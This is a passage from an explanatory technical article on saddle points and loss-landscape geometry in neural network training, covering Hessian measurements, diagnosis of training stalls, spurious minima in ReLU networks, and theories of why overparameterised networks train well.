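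With this method they found negative eigenvalues throughout training, with saddleness mostly below 0.1 after the warm-up, a state they call the edge of convexity. For the three larger models at the three lowest peak learning rates, 79 of 90 checkpoints had a negative eigenvalue and a saddleness of at most 0.1. For the 104-million-weight model, 26 of 30 checkpoints met both conditions at those rates, but only 18 of 30 did at the next three higher rates. The 787-million-weight model trained best at a peak rate of 0.0025, just above the three lowest, so the 79 of 90 figure excludes its best setting. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern in two ResNets trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, using the Hessian without rescaling.

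The downward curvature weakened as the learning rate fell. In runs with the smallest model, the curvature was about 850 and the saddleness about 0.09 while the learning rate was constant. Once the learning rate was below half its peak, the curvature was between 56 and 540 and the saddleness was 0.03 or less. In the two-weight network, the negative eigenvalue also shrinks as the weights settle near the minimum, but the experiment does not test whether settling explains the weakening here.

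Training would not stay long at an ordinary strict saddle with a curvature of −850. AdamW averages its gradients, so with momentum of 0.9 each new gradient has a weight of only 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.004, which worked best for the smallest model, the momentum formula from the previous section gives a growth factor of about 1.7 per step, so a displacement from the saddle would grow a million-fold in 26 steps.

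Cai and colleagues replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation at a checkpoint and continued training on that. The run diverged at every learning rate, while training on the true loss stayed stable. The true loss must therefore bend upward again a short way along the direction of downward curvature, or that direction must keep changing, as it did in the LeNet that Alain and colleagues trained. The measurements give the strength of the downward curvature at each checkpoint but do not track its direction between checkpoints.

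### Recognising a real stall

A loss curve can go flat for several reasons, which differ in the gradient, the curvature and how the run responds to a change. The table lists the signs of each that the theory in the earlier sections predicts. The push in the table is a small displacement along the direction of most negative curvature or, for a degenerate saddle, any direction that leads down.

| Cause of the flat loss | Full gradient | Curvature | Lower learning rate | Small push |
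|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict saddle | close to zero | one lasting downward direction | longer wait | shorter wait |
| Degenerate saddle | close to zero | no clear downward direction | longer wait | shorter wait |
| Saddle at which minibatch noise traps SGD | close to zero along the trapped directions | lasting downward direction | escape, once the rate is below the threshold | noise pulls the weights back |
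| Bouncing between steep slopes | large, changing direction | steep upward, at the stability limit | loss falls | no lasting effect |
| Long, gentle slope | small but steady | weak in the direction of travel | slower progress | little effect |

The size of the gradient is not a reliable sign of whether training is stuck at a saddle. A small gradient may come from a gentle slope, and a large one may come from a few steep directions while another part of the network sits at a saddle. The matrix factorisation experiment described earlier ended in such a mixed state. Similarly, strong downward curvature somewhere in a language model does not rule out that some neurons are stuck near zero. It is therefore better to measure the gradient and curvature separately for parts of the network, such as one neuron or a pair of near-identical ones.

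Near a critical point, the gradient along each Hessian eigenvector is about the eigenvalue times the distance from the point in that direction. Dividing the gradient by the eigenvalue therefore estimates the distance, which should be small near a saddle in every direction with noticeable curvature. If a plateau passes this test, the downward direction should also stay the same from one checkpoint to the next.

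The existing evidence for stalls covers only parts of this list. Small networks that start from tiny weights do stall near known saddles, as the section on stages described. The ResNet-18 trained with many wrong labels lost rank, as expected if it was trapped, but nobody measured its Hessian. For a large model, the most direct test would be to save a checkpoint on a plateau and continue training from it twice with the same minibatches. One run would first get a small push along the downward direction. If its loss starts to fall much sooner than the other run's, the original run was stuck at a saddle. If both runs improve at the same time, something else caused the plateau.

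## Does saddle structure explain why overparameterised networks train well?

Saddle structure only partly explains why overparameterised networks train well. It explains why training succeeds on a few problems, such as recovering a low-rank matrix, where every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict. Ordinary networks have bad local minima and degenerate saddles, so the same argument fails for them. Adding a few neurons turns some of the bad minima into saddles. Very wide networks can reach zero training loss without coming near a saddle, but the proofs need far more neurons than practical networks have.

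In this section, m is the number of hidden neurons in the network being trained, k is the smallest number of hidden neurons that can fit the target exactly, and N is the number of training examples.

### The landscape argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum.
2. Every saddle is strict.
3. Gradient descent from a random start does not converge to a strict saddle.

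A run that converges therefore ends at a global minimum. The two-weight network satisfies the first two conditions, since its only critical points are the strict saddle at the origin and the minima with w₁w₂ = 1.

Matrix sensing, a larger case, is the task of recovering an unknown matrix M* of rank r from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries of M* with known weights. Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, write the guess as UVᵀ, where U and V have r columns each. They minimise half the mean squared error of the measurements plus ⅛‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖². The extra term keeps U and V balanced. Without it, doubling U and halving V would leave the loss unchanged.

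Their theorem mainly requires that, for every matrix of rank at most 2r, the mean squared measurement is within 5% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Gaussian measurement weights meet this condition with high probability if the number of measurements is at least a constant times (d₁ + d₂)r, where M* has d₁ rows and d₂ columns. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5, that is a constant times 10,000 measurements, compared with a million entries.

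Under this condition, every local minimum gives UVᵀ = M*. The theorem also covers nearly critical points. If the gradient norm is below ε and no curvature is below about −σ, where σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of M*, the point is within about ε/σ of a global minimum. Guarantees for noisy methods need this stronger form because those methods stop at approximate second-order stationary points.

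A simpler loss shows why the saddles are strict. Take ½‖UUᵀ − M‖², where M = ZZᵀ and Z has the same shape as U. Rotating the columns of Z does not change ZZᵀ, so choose the rotation that brings Z closest to U. Let Δ = Z − U be the direction from U to this global minimum, and let E = UUᵀ − M be the error. At a critical point, the second derivative of the loss along Δ is

‖ΔΔᵀ‖² − 3‖E‖²

The first term is at most 2‖E‖², so the second derivative is at most −‖E‖². The loss therefore curves downward towards the nearest global minimum at every critical point with a non-zero error. If U is a single number and M = 1, the saddle is at U = 0, where Δ = 1 and E = −1. The formula gives 1 − 3 = −2, which is the second derivative of ½(u² − 1)² at zero. In matrix sensing, the measurements distort these squared lengths by at most 5%, which is too little to change the sign.

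The same framework covers matrix completion, which means filling in a matrix's missing entries, if enough entries are observed at random and the matrix is not concentrated in a few rows or columns. For phase retrieval with n unknowns, Sun, Qu and Wright (2016) proved in *A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval* that about n log³ n random measurements are enough to make every local minimum global and every saddle strict. *Nearly optimal bounds for the global geometric landscape of phase retrieval* (2022) lowers this to about n log n. With 1,000 unknowns and equal constants, that would be about 48 times fewer measurements.

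In networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input, every local minimum of the loss is global and every saddle point has a direction of downward curvature, provided the layer is wide enough. *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (2018) proves this when the number of hidden units, m, is at least the number of inputs. For a slightly perturbed loss, it is enough that m(m + 1)/2 exceeds the number of training examples. With 60,000 examples of 784 inputs each, the size of MNIST, the first condition requires 784 units and the second requires 346. *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (2017) proves a similar theorem but gives no lower limit on the strength of the downward curvature, so it does not bound the training time.

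### Where the argument breaks

The second step fails for linear networks with three or more weight matrices, because they have degenerate saddles. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives this as a reason to doubt that the landscape argument extends to deep networks.

The first step fails even for small ReLU networks. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a network that sums the outputs of m ReLU neurons. The target is a sum of k ReLU neurons with orthogonal unit weight vectors, so a network with m = k can fit it exactly. The loss is averaged over the whole Gaussian input distribution, so limited data is not a factor.

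They ran gradient descent from 1,000 Xavier starts for each pair of sizes up to 20. When a run stopped with a loss above zero, they used exact arithmetic to bound the gradient, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue and the third derivatives. These bounds proved that a true local minimum with a loss above zero lay within two millionths of the stopping point.

| Target neurons k | Runs ending at a bad minimum, m = k | Runs ending at a bad minimum, m = k + 1 |
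|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra neurons, no run ended at a bad minimum. For any one size, 1,000 such runs suggest that the true rate of bad minima is below about 0.3%. But with one extra neuron, that rate rises quickly with k, so two extra neurons may not be enough for larger targets.

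In the bad minimum for k = 6, five neurons each nearly match a different target neuron. The sixth points mostly away from the remaining target neuron, and the other five compensate by tilting towards it. The loss is 0.025, compared with about 1.02 for always predicting the mean target output. Such minima are common in this setting, but their loss is fairly low.

Safran and Shamir's result is consistent with an earlier theorem by Soudry and Carmon, who proved that a ReLU network with at least as many first-layer weights as training examples has zero training error at every local minimum where the loss is differentiable. Safran and Shamir average over infinitely many inputs, so no network has enough weights to meet that condition.

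### What a few extra neurons change

Extra neurons help partly because they turn bad minima into saddles. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) proved this in the same setting in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*. Their proof starts from a bad minimum of a network with m ≤ k and splits one neuron, replacing its weight vector w with two vectors, αw and (1 − α)w. If the lengths of all the weight vectors add up to at most k, splitting at least one of the neurons this way gives a saddle for every α between 0 and 1. The loss has a Hessian here because averaging over Gaussian inputs smooths out the ReLU kinks.

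They could not prove that every bad minimum meets the condition on lengths, but every one they found did. They searched by running gradient descent 500 times for each k from 6 to 100, and again from very large initial weights. Splitting any neuron at any of these minima produced a saddle.

*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2022) shows how many extra neurons it takes to remove particular families of minima. In one family, all neurons play the same role, and one extra neuron turns all of these minima into saddles. In another, one neuron plays a different role from the rest, as in the example with k = 6. These minima exist for every k of 6 or more when m = k, and for every k of 8 or more with one extra neuron. With two extra neurons they are gone. Safran and Shamir first found bad minima in their runs at these same sizes.

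The new saddles can be quite flat. For the first family, the downward curvature approaches

¼ − (1 + √5)/(4π) ≈ −0.0075

as k grows. With η = 0.1, a displacement of 10⁻⁶ would take about 18,000 steps to grow to 1 at that curvature. The extra neuron also leaves the loss at the critical point almost unchanged, so training still has to leave a place that used to be a minimum.

Neither result rules out bad minima in the wider network, because new ones could appear that do not come from a narrower network. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir proved that with m = k the loss curves upward in every direction around each global minimum, but with any extra neurons, points with downward curvature lie arbitrarily close to every global minimum where the loss is differentiable. This is consistent with the negative eigenvalues that others have measured late in training.

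### Counting saddles and global minima

*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) compares the number of saddles with the number of global minima as a network gets wider. It assumes that the activation function is smooth and that a network with k neurons can reach zero loss in only one way, apart from reordering its neurons.

Suppose k = 2, and call the two neurons A and B. A network with two neurons has two global minima, AB and BA, which are separate points. With three neurons there are 12 flat sets of global minima:

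- In six of them, one neuron appears twice: AAB, ABA, BAA, ABB, BAB and BBA. The outgoing weights of the two copies add up to the original one.
- In the other six, the third neuron is a spare. Its outgoing weight is zero and its incoming weights can be anything. There are six ways to order A, B and the spare.

These sets are connected. If the spare's incoming weights move until they equal A's, the outgoing weight can shift from A to the spare, and A becomes the new spare. The loss stays at zero throughout. Şimşek and colleagues proved that one extra neuron is enough to connect all the global minima in this way.

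Now let C be a critical point of a network with one neuron. It gives only one critical set in the three-neuron network, CCC. In general, a critical point of a network with r neurons gives as many sets as there are ways to assign m neurons to r types, using each type at least once:

G(r, m) = Σ (−1)^(r−i) · (r choose i) · iᵐ, summed over i from 1 to r

For larger k, saddles outnumber global minima at first. The table is based on their formulas for k = 10 and on the assumption, which they also make in one comparison, that each smaller width has exactly one distinct critical point.

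| Width m | Sets of global minima | Critical sets from narrower networks | Critical sets per set of global minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 99 million | 27 |
| 11 | 240 million | 1.4 billion | 5.8 |
| 12 | 9.1 billion | 19 billion | 2.1 |
| 13 | 259 billion | 244 billion | 0.94 |
| 20 | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 5.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.017 |

Their experiments are consistent with this. With a target made of four neurons, networks of width 5 reached a global minimum from only some of 50 random starts, while networks of width 45 always did.

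But the counts alone do not explain this result. All of these sets have zero volume, and the number of sets does not determine how many starting points lead to each. If the critical sets contain only strict saddles, a random start has probability zero of converging to any of them, however many there are. Such sets could still slow training, and other critical sets contain local minima (see the section on types of saddle). There may also be critical points that do not come from narrower networks.

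### Training that never meets a saddle

The main rival explanation is that a very wide network reaches zero loss so close to its starting point that it never has to leave a saddle. This is the lazy regime. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved it for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)

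The incoming weights wᵢ start as standard Gaussian vectors, and each outgoing weight aᵢ is fixed at 1 or −1.

Their proof follows the outputs instead of the weights. Let u be the list of the network's outputs on the N training examples and y the list of targets, so that the loss is ½‖u − y‖². Under gradient flow,

du/dt = −K(u − y)

where K is an N × N matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the gradients of outputs i and j with respect to the weights. It measures how much a step that corrects one output also changes the other. The size of the loss gradient depends on the same matrix:

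‖∇L‖² = (u − y)ᵀK(u − y)

If all the eigenvalues of K are positive, the gradient is zero only where the loss is zero. So saddles with a non-zero loss exist only where K has a zero eigenvalue. In the two-weight network, K is the single number w₁² + w₂², which is zero only at the origin, where the saddle is.

Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of K at the start of training in the limit of infinite width. It is positive if no two inputs are parallel. If the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 during training, then

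‖u(t) − y‖² ≤ e^(−λ₀t) ‖u(0) − y‖²

so the error shrinks exponentially, with no plateau. Width keeps K from changing. Each neuron needs to move only a distance proportional to 1/√m, because m neurons share the work, so a network four times as wide moves each neuron half as far. Few ReLU units then switch on or off for any example, and K stays close to its initial value.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved a similar result for deep ReLU networks trained by gradient descent or SGD. Near the random initialisation, the squared length of the gradient is at least proportional to the loss, so that region has "no saddle point or critical point of any order". Zou, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient descent optimizes over-parameterized deep ReLU networks*, showed that less width is enough for classification.

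The table gives the widths that these proofs require, leaving out constants and logarithms. D is the depth and φ is the smallest distance between inputs. Zou and colleagues measure φ only between inputs with different labels. The last column also leaves out λ₀ and φ, and including them would make the numbers larger.

| Result | Network | Width | With N = 1,000 and D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du, Zhai and colleagues | one hidden ReLU layer | N⁶/λ₀⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
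| Du, Lee and colleagues | deep residual, smooth activation | N⁴D² | 10¹⁴ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | deep ReLU | N²⁴D¹²/φ⁸ | 10⁸⁴ |
| Zou and colleagues | deep ReLU | N¹⁴D¹⁶/φ⁴ | 10⁵⁸ |

The third number is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰. The theorems do not apply to any network that people train, although these widths are sufficient, not necessary, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues say they did not try to reduce the exponents.

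In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019), the width required for one hidden layer also contains a factor 1/ε², where ε is the scale of the initial weights. Initial weights ten times smaller therefore require a hundred times the width. Small initial weights put a network near the saddle at the origin, where K is close to zero.

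### The objection that real networks learn features

In the lazy regime, the hidden neurons' incoming weights barely change during training, so the network does not learn new features. Real networks do learn new features, as when the neurons in the modular addition network described earlier formed groups that each responded to one frequency. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training in practice often moves the weights further than their theory allows.

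They also plotted the loss around each point on the path of SGD for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, along the gradient and along the direction of most negative curvature. Moving along the gradient lowered the loss well, and using the negative curvature reduced it little further. So a large gradient and weak downward curvature can persist even after the weights leave the region the theorem covers.

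Lazy-regime theory also cannot explain the effect of adding one or two neurons, because it applies only to very large widths, as Safran, Yehudai and Shamir point out. They cite a proof that it cannot explain how networks learn even a single ReLU neuron unless the width is exponential in the input dimension.

### The mean-field account

In 2018, Chizat and Bach proposed a different account of wide networks, in which the neurons do move. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average over the neurons instead of their sum divided by √m. Each neuron then has to move substantially to change the output. In the infinite-width limit, called the mean-field limit, the distribution of the neurons' weights describes the network, and gradient flow moves that distribution.

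They proved that if the distribution converges and its starting neurons cover every direction, the limit is a global minimum. If training settled anywhere else, a small new neuron pointing in some direction could lower the loss. Because the neurons cover all directions, even at a saddle some of them already point close to that direction, and they grow.

The theorem gives no convergence rate and requires infinite width. Covering every direction with a finite number of neurons takes a great many of them. With 100 inputs, a random direction has a chance of less than 10⁻¹⁶ of lying within 45 degrees of a given one. Du, Lee and colleagues note that such results cover only one hidden layer and may need exponentially many neurons. According to Du, Zhai and colleagues, the ReLU case was also not fully rigorous.

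### How much does each account explain?

Work from 2025 and 2026 connects these accounts only in small models, such as the diagonal linear networks of Nishiyama and Imaizumi and the two ReLU neurons of Li and colleagues. The splitting results of Ding and colleagues apply to smooth networks with one hidden layer of any width, but do not rule out other bad minima. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey of the symmetries behind many of these saddles, calls symmetry an underexplored way to understand training.

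Under the stated conditions, the landscape argument fully explains where training ends for low-rank matrix problems and networks with squared units. For small ReLU networks, the best explanation of why extra neurons help is that they remove bad minima. With 18 target neurons, for example, 90% of runs ended at a bad minimum when the network had 18 neurons, and none did when it had 20. The extra neurons turn bad minima into saddles, so this explanation also depends on the results on escaping saddles.

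The argument based on K fits wide image classifiers better. They can fit even random labels, and some have 100 times as many weights as training examples. With that many weights, all of K's eigenvalues can be positive, and a point where they all are cannot be a saddle with non-zero loss. This condition does not require the weights to stay near their initial values, so it could hold in networks far narrower than the theorems require. Nobody has proved that it holds throughout training at those widths.

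Large language models fit none of these accounts well. The 124-million-weight models in *Nothing from Something* processed about 48 billion tokens in training. K would need at least one row for every predicted token, but its rank cannot exceed the number of weights. Unless the training text repeats hundreds of times, K must therefore have some zero eigenvalues whatever the weights are. The network then has too few weights to fit every token and cannot reach zero loss, so a proof that wide networks reach it does not explain why these models train well.
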